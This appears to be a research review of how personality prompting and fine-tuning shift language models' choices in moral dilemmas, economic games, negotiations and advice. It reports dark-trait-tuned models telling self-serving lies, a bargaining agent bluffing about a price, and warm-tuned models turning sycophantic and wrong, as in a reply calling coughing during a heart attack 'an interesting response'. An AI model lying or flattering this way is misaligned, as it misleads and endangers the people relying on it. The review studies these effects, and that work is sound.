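The models then responded to 20 moral dilemmas about whether to take a harmful action. In ten, the harm would produce a better result overall, so a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences favors it, while one based on duties forbids it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. In another test of six trials, the model sent a message to someone who knew less than it did about the payoffs. In three trials, lying would benefit the model and hurt the other person. In the other three, honesty would help the other person with little or no loss to the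 model.

Each model took the tests five times. The table gives the averages for the base models and the four dark variants, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Trained toward | Endorsed harm, both theories reject it | Endorsed harm, theories conflict | Self-serving lies, out of 3 | Helpful honest messages, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.3% (8.5) | 49.6% (9.3) | 1.03 (0.47) | 2.41 (0.50) |
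| Machiavellianism | 54.0% (26.5) | 71.2% (24.5) | 1.43 (0.86) | 2.23 (1.14) |
| Narcissism | 40.3% (15.8) | 67.5% (14.7) | 1.62 (0.79) | 1.81 (0.87) |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% (26.8) | 70.6% (21.9) | 1.53 (0.84) | 2.02 (1.06) |
| All three | 44.3% (22.4) | 71.9% (18.4) | 1.44 (0.57) | 2.31 (0.80) |

All four dark variants endorsed more harm and told more self-serving lies than the base models. The combined variant's honesty barely changed when telling the truth required little sacrifice, so it had become more selfish without lying indiscriminately.

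Lulla and colleagues stress that the training data never told the models to deceive or harm anyone, but some of the statements come close. The Machiavellian set trained models to strongly disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to strongly agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. A model trained on these answers would not have to generalize far to lie in a scenario. The narcissism set is better evidence that the effect extends beyond the training data, because most of its statements are about topics such as leadership, compliments and looking in the mirror. Models trained on it still endorsed nearly twice as much harm as the base models in cases where both theories reject it.

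### One dark character instead of three traits

Lulla and colleagues checked the traits with the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire that shares no items with the training sets. All the dark variants scored higher on it than the base models. But every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained toward. The models trained toward Machiavellianism even scored higher on psychopathy (3.86 out of 5) than the models trained toward psychopathy (3.58).

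Base models started higher on Machiavellianism (2.73) than on psychopathy (2.16), so comparing gains is fairer than comparing final scores. Psychopathy scores rose the most in all four variants, including the one trained toward narcissism. The training seems to have produced the same generally unpleasant character, whichever questionnaire it used.

The researchers also gave the tests to 318 people, 277 of whom completed them all, and argue that the models' behavior closely mirrors human patterns. Some of the results do match well. Among people, willingness to endorse harm when the theories conflict was the strongest positive predictor of Machiavellianism, and the Machiavellian models endorsed the most harm where both theories reject it.

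The match for narcissism is much weaker. Narcissistic models told the most lies, and lying was one of the measures that helped to predict narcissism in people. However, the statistical model for narcissism predicted the scores of people it had not been fitted to less accurately than guessing the average would have (R² = −0.09). Training toward psychopathy raised harm endorsement from 22% to 50% in the clearest dilemmas, but the statistical model that best predicted psychopathy in people used sex, age and two measures of empathy, and none of the dilemmas or lies.

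### Other explanations for the choices

A model trained on a few dozen one-line answers may simply be worse at following a scenario. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting to short answers made their models less useful in general and worse at following instructions. The same problem affects research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from lost ability.

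If the dark models had started guessing, they would have endorsed harm about 50% of the time in both sets of dilemmas. That could explain the rise from 22% to 44%, but not the rise from 50% to 72%. Guessing would also have lowered the number of helpful honest messages to about 1.5 out of 3, but the combined variant still sent 2.31.

A habit of saying yes fits the dilemma results better, because "yes" always meant doing the harm. If the combined variant said yes to 28% of the dilemmas regardless of content and answered the rest as before, it would endorse harm in 44% of cases where both theories reject it and 64% of cases where they conflict. The observed figures were 44% and 72%, so this habit could account for much of the change, although the balanced training answers make such a habit less likely.

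A method from psychology estimates concern for consequences by subtracting the endorsement rate in dilemmas where both theories reject harm from the rate in dilemmas where they conflict. The difference is 27.3 points for the base models and 27.6 for the combined variant, so the tuned models weighed consequences about as much as before. The method's estimate of reluctance to do harm whatever the consequences fell from 0.69 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are rough estimates calculated from the averages, but they suggest that the models became less averse to harm or more inclined to say yes.

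Dilemmas in which doing nothing causes the harm would distinguish the two. They would also show how much the wording matters, which could be a lot. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on human feedback had a 45-percentage-point bias toward inaction, compared with 5 points in people.

The instructions may also have contributed. Lulla and colleagues used a standing instruction that described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and asked for behavior that reflected "these traits". The instruction didn't name a trait, so the model must have learned from its training which traits to simulate. But if the instruction was present during the tests, they measured how the model behaved when prompted to play a role.

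Models also differed widely from one another. The standard deviation for endorsing harm that both theories reject rose from 8.5 points to 22.4 in the combined variant, so training probably changed some models a lot and others hardly at all. The reported significance tests appear to count every run separately, although five runs of one model are not equivalent to runs of five different models. A rough calculation that counts each of the seven base models once puts the rises in harm endorsement at 2.4 and 2.9 standard errors and the rise in lies at only 1.5. The usual threshold is about two, so the evidence for increased lying is weaker. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model could make the test more sensitive.

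The light variants are the best evidence that the short-answer format doesn't explain the changes in scores. They had the same items, answer format and amount of training as the dark variants, but their average score on the Short Dark Triad fell to 1.89, below the base models' score on any of its three parts. Damage from training on short answers would not raise one group's scores and lower the other's. Lulla and colleagues also plot the light variants' choices, which are what this section is about, but they report averages only for the questionnaire.

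A neutral-data control would still help, because ordinary training after a model's first stage may change how it cooperates. *Coopshift* (2026) examines this by comparing 21 checkpoints from seven open model families, saved at successive stages of training, on the same set of games. For the dark triad models, the control could be a copy trained on questionnaire answers about food.

Each choice was a single number in reply to a text and had no consequences for the model. The researchers left out two gambling tasks and a game of stealthy takeovers, all of which depend on feedback from one move to the next. A model that picks the option to lie in a single reply might behave differently when the person it lied to can respond.

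### Training the choices directly

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained on choices instead of self-descriptions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example included step-by-step reasoning and the intended player's best strategy. They trained one version to maximize only its own payoff and another to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

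Suppose the moral player faces the payoffs from the start of this section and expects the other player to cooperate 30% of the time. Cooperating would earn it 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points on average, and defecting would earn 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1, or 2.2. If everyone acted the same way, cooperating would earn 3 and defecting 1. The moral player averages the two results for each choice, getting 1.95 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting, so it cooperates. The self-interested player uses only the first calculation, so it defects.

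Lu and colleagues tested both models on three games, running each set of payoffs 50 times. The table compares the models with the original GPT-4o and with people from an earlier experiment.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after the other player does | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
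| Trust game: send the money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return the money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Fine-tuning reversed the decision that most resembled the training examples. The original model almost always rewarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while the model trained to be self-interested never did. Instructing GPT-4o to be self-interested without training it had much less effect, and it still cooperated at high rates. Removing the description of the player's identity from the tuned models' instructions made little difference, so the effect of training didn't depend on that description.

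The change was less consistent outside the training game. The self-interested model took more every time in the prisoner's dilemma but returned the money in 55% of trust games. In these versions of the games, returning money in the trust game and rewarding cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are the same choice: either both players get a good payoff, or the player takes more and leaves the other with the least. The model seems to have learned how to answer a particular kind of problem better than it learned to be selfish.

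It also refused every offer in the most unequal ultimatum game, where accepting would have earned 15 points and refusing 10. Lu and colleagues say that the moral preference they trained implies proposing unequal splits and accepting any offer, yet the moral model always offered an equal split and accepted about half of the unequal offers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* notes that small sets of games can't separate a general disposition from behavior specific to one kind of game, and the three games here illustrate this problem.

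Fine-tuning also had some effect outside games. Asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, the original, self-interested and moral versions of GPT-4o all approved. But the self-interested model's stated willingness to buy one was 20 out of 100 with a family member riding along and 87.5 with a coworker, while the moral model's was 66 and 67. In a simulated market with two sellers and instructions that stressed long-run profit, the original model charged $1.84, the self-interested model $1.73 and the moral model $1.64. The competitive price was about $1.47. The pricing results come from only three runs for each pair of sellers and each prompt.

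These results make those of Lulla and colleagues more surprising. Training on 400 worked examples of one game didn't make a model selfish in a closely related game, yet training on 36 questionnaire answers made models callous in dilemmas. Perhaps the questionnaire answers describe a kind of person whose behavior the model's training data often describes, while the payoff examples mainly teach a calculation. That would also explain why the three dark traits had such similar effects. If so, training a model toward agreeableness might also change its choices in games, but it would then act the way writers usually portray agreeable people.

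### Big Five traits in prompted models

The personality-tuned models in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* wrote dialogues for judges to rate but played no games. Most experiments that combine Big Five traits with games have used prompting, including all those in this part.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a personality questionnaire. All three rated themselves about 4.2 or 4.3 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programmed opponents, such as one that always defects and one that copies the model's last move.

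In one version of the experiment, the researchers told each model its own scores before it played. GPT-5, which had often defected in the last round, then cooperated almost all the time with opponents that cooperated in return. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also cooperated more, including with opponents that took advantage of them, and earned slightly fewer points. The self-description affected the models' play much more once it was in the prompt, but repeating the score should have changed little if the agreeableness a model reports already guided its play.

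Setting agreeableness to 1 in the prompt had a far larger effect. GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating altogether, even with an opponent that always cooperated. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated so much with hostile opponents that it earned less than under any other personality setting, while GPT-5 cooperated more cautiously. The other four traits made little difference to either model.

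In people, agreeableness is only weakly linked to cooperation in such games. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, because it described someone with a score of 1 as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" and someone with a score of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting". A model given these descriptions needs to know very little about agreeable people to decide whether to press "Cooperate".

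When Yeh and colleagues moved models along a scale between two opposite prompts, the amount given in the dictator game correlated with honesty-humility (0.74) and agreeableness (0.49), but not with emotionality (−0.03). The traits fall in the same order in human studies. The first two correlations are about three times as large as in humans, which is expected because the scale ran between extremes and only the order of sentences in the prompt varied otherwise, while people differ in many other ways. The prompts again described the relevant behavior, for example by saying that the player never takes advantage of others.

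Prompts made only of adjectives match human behavior less well. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, prompted models at nine levels of a trait and had them respond to offers in an ultimatum game over $10. As agreeableness rose, the models generally accepted more offers, as agreeable people do. As openness rose, every model accepted fewer, although open people accept more unfair offers. Except with GPT-4, the effect didn't rise steadily from level to level, so asking for slightly more of a trait could sometimes produce less of the behavior.

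Zakazov and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. In a human study, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they found it hard to refuse the experimenter. The models gave weaker shocks when prompted to be more agreeable. GPT-4o stopped at shock level 5.5 on average when prompted to be extremely agreeable, and at 33.9 when prompted to be extremely disagreeable. The researchers suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the character was.

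This fits the single dark character that Lulla and colleagues produced by fine-tuning. The choice of test also matters. An experimenter who used only the prisoner's dilemma would conclude that a prompted model understands agreeableness, because being good and being agreeable lead to the same move in that game. Milgram's experiment separates the two, as would any dilemma in which going along with someone does harm.

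The effects of a prompt also depend on the model. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), GPT-4o's ultimatum offers without a persona clustered around 40 coins, while Claude's peaked at 50. Adding behavioral traits made the models refuse more unfair offers and respond more like people, but the size of the change varied by model.

### Can models predict their own transfers?

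A trait score predicts a model's behavior indirectly. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a more direct prediction. The models played the first player in a trust game, who can send up to $10 to a second player, with each dollar sent being tripled. Each model took on 50 personas that differed in age, education, political views, Big Five traits and other respects. Before the game, the researchers asked the model how it expected each characteristic to affect trust, or how many dollars people with that characteristic would send.

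The predictions were often right about the order of the transfers but wrong about the size of the effects. When Gemma 2, one of three models tested, predicted dollar amounts, the typical rank correlation between its predictions and its later transfers was 0.83, compared with 0.50 for the larger Llama model and zero for the smaller one. All three models put the openness groups in exactly the right order, but the share of the differences in transfers that they attributed to openness was too high by about 0.55, on a scale where 1 would mean that openness explained everything.

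Explaining the rules of the game before asking about trust did not make the predictions more accurate overall. Showing a model its own predictions while it played helped both Llama models, raising the smaller one's typical rank correlation from 0.40 to 1.00, but reduced Gemma's from 0.40 to about zero. When the researchers slightly altered the predictions they showed, the models' transfers did not reliably follow the altered versions. In games of several rounds against a fixed partner, most models' forecasts of their own transfers were less accurate for rounds further ahead.

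The failure may lie partly in how the researchers asked. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used a chain of repeated predictions, run until the answers settled, instead of a single stated belief to estimate how much money a model expects people to return. For GPT-4.1, this estimate was a better predictor of how much the model itself returned than the alternatives tested. The same method could show whether trait fine-tuning changes what a model expects of other people. A model that has learned to rate itself as more trusting, but still expects others to keep the money, would probably send no more than before.

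## Do trait-shaped models negotiate and work with others differently?

Models prompted to have a disagreeable personality bargain very differently from other models, and some almost never close a deal. Nearly all the evidence comes from trait prompting. No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a model toward a Big Five trait and then recorded the prices it agreed to.

*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* comes closest to testing whether trait-shaped models negotiate differently. Its tuned models argued over a mask rule and over who should lead a meeting, but the study didn't record who got their way. *AgreeMate* (2024) examines how fine-tuning and personality affect models that haggle, but it treats the two as separate influences. Its aggressive agents tended to dominate and get better deals, while its passive agents negotiated more smoothly.

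### Haggling between prompted agents

Agreeable sellers did worse in Huang and Hadfi's 2024 simulation, as they did among Barry and Friedman's students, and the simulation also shows how they lost money. The researchers took 60 listings from a collection of Craigslist bargains, each with a seller's listing price and a buyer's target price that the other side couldn't see. Each agent's instructions contained 15 adjectives, three for each Big Five trait, such as "generous" for high agreeableness and "stingy" for low. The words "very" and "a bit" set the strength. The agents had up to 20 rounds to agree, and a separate model extracted the price from each message.

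Agreeable sellers conceded faster (correlation of 0.26) and settled in fewer rounds (−0.22). Conscientious sellers conceded less (−0.10) and earned more (0.13). Some disagreeable agents bluffed. One seller with a listing price of $50 for a stereo speaker told the buyer the price was $80, then offered to "meet halfway" and sold it for $60.

Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Agreeableness hurt Llama 3 about equally as a buyer (−0.24) and as a seller (−0.25). GPT-3.5 answered a 50-item personality questionnaire in line with its assigned profile, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.84, but the researchers report no significant correlations between its traits and its bargaining.

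That would be a clear gap between self-report and behavior, but the paper's own table contradicts it. Agreeableness in GPT-3.5 buyers correlated with earning less (−0.19), closing more deals (0.26) and finishing sooner (−0.37). All three correlations were statistically significant and stronger than those for GPT-4 buyers. Some other GPT-3.5 correlations of about 0.15 were not significant, whereas 0.05 was enough for GPT-4, so the GPT-3.5 experiment was probably much smaller. Agreeableness seems to have affected GPT-3.5's bargaining too, and there may have been too little data to show much about the other traits.

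In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, agents with assigned personalities negotiated a refund. Highly agreeable agents had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents also reached a resolution in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for the disagreeable ones. Which agents did better depends on whether they are judged by a customer who wants the whole refund or a company that wants fewer unresolved complaints.

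### The same dispute with people and with models

Huang and Hadfi compared their agents with published findings about people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, compared people and prompted models in the same situation. Their human data came from KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller over a jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The two sides argue about a refund, the removal of negative reviews and an apology. They used 248 conversations in which both people had completed a Big Five questionnaire.

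They then simulated the dispute 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each agent a personality drawn from the range found among the human participants and described it with adjectives, as Huang and Hadfi did.

Kwon and colleagues measured tactics as well as outcomes. They counted proposals, concessions and statements of need as cooperative, and threats and appeals to rules as competitive. They defined escalation as a competitive reply to a message that wasn't competitive. The table gives the statistically significant links between a speaker's own traits and each measure.

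| Measure | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | None | Agreeable: fewer; extraverted: more | Agreeable: fewer | Agreeable: fewer; conscientious, open: more |
| Accepting an offer | Neurotic: less likely | None | Extraverted: less likely | None |
| Not walking away | None | Open: less likely | None | Neurotic: less likely |
| Share of competitive messages | Extraverted: more | Extraverted, neurotic: more | None | Extraverted: more |
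| Returning cooperation | Open: more | Agreeable: more | None | Extraverted, agreeable: more |
| Escalating | None | Agreeable: less | Agreeable: less; neurotic: more | None |

The models differed most clearly from people in how traits affected the points scored. Agreeableness lowered the score in all three models, whereas no trait had a detectable effect on people's scores. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one, but no model reproduced either effect. The closest match was that extraverts used more competitive messages, which was true of people, GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

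The human pattern is a weak standard, however. Kwon and colleagues tested nine measures against ten traits, five for the speaker and five for the partner. With 90 tests, four or five should come out significant by chance alone. Seven were significant for people, seven for Claude, eleven for Gemini and eighteen for GPT-4o mini. The tests are not independent, so the comparison with chance is rough, but some of the human links that the models "missed" may not be real.

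The effect of agreeableness on points is more convincing because it was strong in all three models, but part of it may come from the design. Agreeable people in KODIS cared more about the apology, so the researchers gave it more weight for agreeable agents too, which could change how many points they earned from the same deal.

Scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini scored about 34 points more as the seller than as the buyer, while Claude scored about 24 points less. Human sellers scored about 6 points less than human buyers. Among highly extraverted speakers, people mostly began with facts and turned to proposals and concessions later, while the models mostly began with proposals and made concessions earlier. This difference isn't visible in the final scores.

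### Disagreeable agents in a team

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested whether a trait prompt affects a team's work or only how its members talk. Teams of three agents wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs haggled over consumer products. In the main experiments, every agent in a team had the same personality. The disagreeable prompt began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish".

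The researchers sorted the agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments. In the coding teams, the share of messages that were questions, disagreements or suggestions rose from 44% to 93% for GPT-4o and Grok-3, from 77% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 68% to 95% for DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek's agents became curt and made more suggestions, while the others mostly disagreed more. The table compares teams without a personality prompt with disagreeable teams. Milestones are steps toward a finished project, counted by a model judge.

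| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |

Only Grok-3's coding result fell by a statistically significant amount. Claude's agents insulted one another ("you incompetent fool") but still completed as many milestones as before. Keluskar and colleagues argue that code has to satisfy formal rules no matter how its writers treat one another, whereas a research proposal depends directly on its writers' discussion.

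This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that coding is protected is weaker than it looks. Three of the four models completed fewer coding milestones when disagreeable. GPT-4o's drop was about half a standard deviation, with an interval from a small gain to a drop of 1.46 standard deviations. Its drop in research was 1.41, so the coding experiment can't rule out equally serious damage. Claude also doesn't fit the explanation, because its research teams did as well as before.

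High agreeableness made little difference to coding or research, but it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models cooperative, leaving little room for more. This could also limit what a developer gains by tuning a chatbot for agreeableness, except on tasks that depend on agreeing.

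The harm a single disagreeable agent does depends on its position in the team. With one in the first position, GPT-4o research teams completed 9.7 milestones, close to the 10.5 of ordinary teams. With one in the second position, they completed only 4.2. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied debates where a stronger model speaks after two weaker ones. Prompting only the stronger model to be disagreeable helped it keep its influence and improved the final answers, so stubbornness can help a group when the stubborn agent is right.

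### Is it a trait or a refusal?

An agent whose instructions say "very uncooperative" might close no deals because it takes those words as an order not to agree. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues added a control group of agents instructed to keep making proposals but never accept one. They compared how often agents in each group moved away from their opening offer.

Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved in 90% of negotiations, almost as often as agents without a personality prompt (95%), while control agents, which were simply banned from accepting, moved in 63%. Claude's disagreeable agents moved in 36% of negotiations, and its control agents never moved. DeepSeek's disagreeable agents moved less often than its control agents (47% versus 87%). The personality prompt therefore had a different effect from the ban, and the difference varied by model.

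The researchers also wrote a politer version of the prompt, describing an agent that is direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. With it, GPT-4o closed 16% of bargains, DeepSeek 7% and Claude 10%. These rates are well below those of agents without a personality prompt but well above the 0% or 1% of the original disagreeable agents, so much of the original effect came from the hostile adjectives.

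Even the polite version tells the agent to be skeptical of consensus, which is close to telling it not to agree. The controls show that the agents were still bargaining, but not that they bargained as disagreeable people do. A more direct test would check which offers the agents reject. Suppose a buyer values a remote control at $50 and the seller's final offer is $30. A tough negotiator might push for $25 but would take $30 rather than lose the deal. An agent that rejects $30 as readily as $60 is refusing to agree, whatever its personality.

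### What changing the weights can do to bargaining

Fine-tuning can change how a model negotiates, although the available studies trained models on negotiation itself and not on a personality trait. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players make alliances in private messages but don't have to keep their promises.

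The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three models on 18,420 messages people sent in rounds where they gained territory. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the 24-billion-weight Magistral. Each model then wrote replies at 1,000 points in human games, and a model judge marked which of eight tactics each reply used, such as proposing a move, giving reasons, building rapport or apologizing.

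Fine-tuning brought all three models' mix of tactics closer to that of humans. DeepSeek-R1, which had started furthest away, improved the most, and Magistral improved the least. The models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies became clearly more human, but they still differed from humans in sharing personal thoughts and offering reassurance.

The models' choice of words changed less consistently. Llama's use of words related to credibility and relationships fell from 0.455 to 0.438, against a human level of 0.317, so training closed about an eighth of the gap. The other two models moved slightly further from the human level on this measure, and Magistral also moved further from it on words related to reasoning. No change exceeded 0.12 standard deviations. Li, Ng and colleagues scored single replies and did not have the tuned models play the game, so their results don't show whether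 the new tactics would win more territory or keep more allies.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) recorded the outcomes of 1,049 games in which one agent tried to get something that another agent held. Agents that refused at the start were the best at keeping it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on persuasion removed this early refusal, and training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one taught it to refuse early. The persuasion result came from a single model and lacked a control trained on data that included refusals, so training on any dialogues without refusals might have had the same effect.

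The result is a warning for anyone who tunes a model on friendly conversation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found a similar problem when a model learned by imitating examples. In one task, the model should have protected what mattered most and traded away the rest, but imitation raised its rate of excessive concessions to 29.4%. Further training that rewarded good outcomes made its concessions more selective. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on the results of its bargains. The buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, and it still reached a deal 92% of the time.

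Training therefore has large effects on outcomes when it targets them, but training on manner may mainly change how a model talks. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) provides a rough comparison from steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. It tested a steered Llama model against a prompted one in Craigslist bargains. With steering, indirect requests rose from 24% to 37% of the buyer's replies and direct language fell from 30% to 19%, but the average price improvement rose only from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of 24 cents on a $200 item.

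A developer might want a model that is warm without being easy to push around, and the customer buying a used car presumably would too. Training for "agreeableness" doesn't separate warmth from dominance. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes that researchers set the two separately and measure how each affects the money an agent earns, the total gain for both sides and the other side's satisfaction.

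### From prompted to tuned models

The main argument for applying the prompting results to tuned models is that both methods draw on the same knowledge. A model learns from its pretraining text how a stingy buyer talks and how little one offers. An adjective in the prompt or a change in the weights can make that behavior more likely. In BIG5-CHAT, prompting and fine-tuning shifted questionnaire scores by similar amounts, and the models that Lulla and colleagues tuned on questionnaire answers also made different choices.

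However, prompt words such as "stingy" and "uncooperative" are close to instructions about what to offer. A model tuned on friendly replies to everyday scenes gets no such instructions and has to generalize from comforting a friend to conceding on a price. Prompting results therefore probably overstate how much a tuned trait would affect the price, although the excessive concessions after imitation training show that the opposite is possible.

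A prompt also stays in the context, so the model processes the words "very uncooperative" again before every offer. A tuned model has no such instruction. Its changed weights affect every reply, but how strongly depends on the text so far. By the tenth round, that text is mostly prices and the other side's arguments, which look nothing like the single exchanges in BIG5-CHAT, so the trait might fade. It could also reinforce itself, because the model's early warm replies stay in the conversation and make further warm replies more likely.

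There is little evidence on whether these traits persist through a conversation. The characters that Maiya and colleagues trained reappeared when a user said "Tell me more" after an untuned reply, but this tests only one further turn and involves no conflict of interest. Chebrolu and colleagues report that the effects of steering persist and grow over several turns. In their emotional conversations, the share of positive replies was about 0.78 with steering and 0.33 for the baseline. However, it was also about 0.78 when they steered neither turn, so steering probably didn't cause the increase.

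Even a short-lived trait can affect a price. Suppose a customer's model offers $7,500 for a car and the seller asks $9,000. If both sides give up 10% of the remaining gap in each round, they meet in the middle at $8,250. If tuning makes the model give up 15% each round while the seller still gives up 10%, the model covers 60% of the original gap and the customer pays $8,400. If the effect disappears after three rounds, the customer still pays about $8,337. More than half of the extra $150 remains because the gap is widest in the early rounds, so the concessions are largest then.

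## Does trait fine-tuning change the advice and help a model gives?

Training a model to sound warm can change the content of its answers as well as their tone. The best evidence is a study in which warm models made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong. A later study disputes that warmth was the cause, at least in small models.

Advice is a useful test of trait fine-tuning because the user asks about their own situation and nobody mentions a trait. For example, a user might ask whether it is sensible to open a restaurant on a street that already has three. An experimenter can score the reply separately for how kind it sounds and for how many problems it raises, such as the competition and the risk to the user's savings. Advice also often takes a single reply, so a trained trait has less time to fade than in a long negotiation.

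Agreeable people tend to avoid conflict and compromise on their own positions, so *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) predicts that models playing agreeable characters will be more sycophantic. A model trained to be warm might also be more sycophantic toward the restaurant customer.

### Training models to sound like a close friend

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to be warmer: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They define warmth as how much a model's text leads users to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness. Warmth is not one of the Big Five traits, but it overlaps with agreeableness.

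The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 replies. The sample had equal shares of several kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and creative writing. They told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts, and checked 50 of the results. They then trained each model on the warm replies with SFT.

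To check that the training worked, the researchers used GPT-2 to compare how likely a reply was after a phrase like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so they tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the tuned models' replies warmer than the original models' were.

The tests were questions with known answers: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers on correctness, not tone. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

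| Questions | Extra errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four, adjusted average | 7.4 |
| User says they are sad | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst conditions.

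A warm model's mistakes can look harmless. Most models will say that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model instead calls coughing "an interesting response" and continues in the same tone. The answer is friendly but dangerous to someone with chest pain.

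To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This widened the gap in error rate between warm and original models from about 7 points to 11. So roughly 4 of the 11 points come from extra agreement with the user, and the warm models would have made the other mistakes anyway.

### Was warmth the cause?

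Fine-tuning on almost anything can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter (734 characters versus 877), but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

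For the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Directness might itself improve accuracy, which would make warmth look more harmful than it is.

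They also prompted the three original models to be warm. This sometimes raised error rates too, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. On questionnaires, by contrast, training added little to what a prompt achieved.

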